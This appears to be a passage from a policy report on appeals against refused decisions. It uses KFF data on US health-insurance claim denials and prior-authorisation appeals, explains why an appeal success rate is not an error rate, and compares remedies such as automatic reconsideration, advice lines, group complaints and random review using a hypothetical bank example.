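American health insurers publish some of the best figures on how rarely people appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims for treatment from providers in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%.

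Other figures concern prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether to cover it. The table includes Medicare Advantage (private plans within the public programme that mainly covers older people) and Medicaid managed care (private plans within the programme for people on low incomes). The 2024 prior-authorisation figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. The 2025 figures, which cover the largest insurers, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

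| Type of refusal | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorisation, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, prior authorisation, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |

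(KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of refusals on appeal in the first row, which leaves 34%. Its raw counts imply that 37% of appeals succeeded.)

On either figure, appeals reversed only about one in 900 refused claims. That rate doesn't show how many unjust refusals stood, because many patients may have had nothing to gain from an appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and only 5% concerned medical necessity.

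Some people probably also don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. The share was 34% among people with Marketplace plans and 58% among those with Medicare. People therefore need to know what they can do about a refusal, as well as that it happened.

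These figures show that people can have a right to appeal while very few decisions are appealed. They do not show which groups lose most as a result, since they do not break appeals down by race. They also do not separate decisions by algorithms from decisions by people.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

It is tempting to conclude from the Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 that four in five refusals were wrong. But the success rate covers only the 11.5% of refusals that someone appealed. Let a be the share of refusals appealed and s the share of appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right result, then:

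a × s ≤ share of all refusals that were wrong ≤ a × s + (1 − a)

The lower limit on the error rate assumes that every refusal nobody appealed was right, and the upper limit assumes that they were all wrong. For Medicare Advantage, the limits are about 9% and 98%, so very little can be inferred about the error rate from the 80.7% success rate of appeals.

Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone refused treatment. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so refusals that nobody appealed would be correct more often than those that were appealed. But a patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may lack a doctor with time to help. A successful appeal also does not always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment.

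The success rate of appeals also depends on how willing an organisation is to reverse its decisions. In 2025 the insurer Centene reversed more than 90% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Centene may have made more bad refusals, or it may have corrected its mistakes more readily.

Comparing success rates between groups can mislead an assessor in the same way. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 300 of the refusals in each group are wrong. In group A, 200 people appeal, including 100 who were wrongly refused. In group B, only 50 appeal, including 40 who were wrongly refused. If the appeal officers decide every case correctly, the success rates are 50% for group A and 80% for group B. The error rates in the first decisions were equal, and the bank corrected 100 mistakes in group A but only 40 in group B. An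 assessor who compared only the success rates might conclude that the first decisions were harsher on group B, or that the appeal officers favoured it.

The bank should therefore report the number of refusals, appeals and successful appeals for each group. To learn the error rate, it also has to check refusals that nobody appealed.

### Comparing remedies

To compare what different remedies would achieve, suppose the bank in the earlier example refuses 1,500 people in each group, 500 of them wrongly. Suppose also that only wrongly refused people appeal, and that a second check finds half of the wrongful refusals it covers.

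| Remedy | Put right in group A | Put right in group B | Files to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeals | 50 | 25 | 150 |
| Automatic reconsideration of every refusal | 250 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Help that raises group B's appeal rate to 20% | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Ordinary appeals and a group complaint about a fault behind 100 wrongful refusals in each group | 140 | 120 | 320 |
| Ordinary appeals and a random review of 150 unappealed refusals in each group | 71 | 48 | 450 |

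Automatic reconsideration corrects the most wrong refusals because nobody has to ask for it. It also takes the most time, 750 hours if each file takes 15 minutes. The second officer may have no new facts, so the bank should invite every refused applicant to send evidence first. The equal result depends on officers being equally good at finding mistakes in both groups. At the detection rates from the earlier trial, 60% in group A and 30% in group B, they would correct 300 refusals in group A and 150 in group B, a much larger gap than ordinary appeals leave.

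Medicare Advantage has a limited version of this remedy. If an insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and HealthCare.gov plans have no such automatic step, and their insurers reversed fewer refusals in 2025. A federal inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to examine the first appeal more closely. The comparison can't prove this, because the programmes cover different patients and treatments. The automatic step also doesn't help people who never appeal, and they are the large majority.

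Help with appeals costs less, but the bank has to check who uses it. Suppose it opens an advice line that raises the appeal rate from 20% to 30% in group A and from 10% to 16% in group B. The number of refusals corrected rises to 75 in group A and 40 in group B. Both groups benefit, but the gap between them grows from 25 to 35. Advisers who speak group B's languages or work with its community organisations might narrow the gap.

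A group complaint suits a fault that affects many people in the same way. One organisation can gather the evidence, and people can benefit without writing their own appeals. The French drivers' complaints about Uber led to a large fine, but a fine goes to the state and doesn't repay drivers' lost earnings. People who join a group complaint should therefore also ask for the decisions about them to be corrected. Group complaints help little with one-off mistakes, such as an officer misreading a single payslip.

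A random review reaches people who would never have appealed or joined a complaint. It corrects few refusals directly, but it is the only remedy here that lets the bank estimate how many mistakes remain without checking every file. The sample has to be large enough to compare the groups, as in an audit, and the estimate has to allow for mistakes the checkers miss. In the example, the checkers would find a wrongful refusal in about 15% of the files when the true share is about 30%. If test files show that the checkers catch half of such mistakes, the bank can divide 15% by 0.5 to get the correct estimate of 30%.
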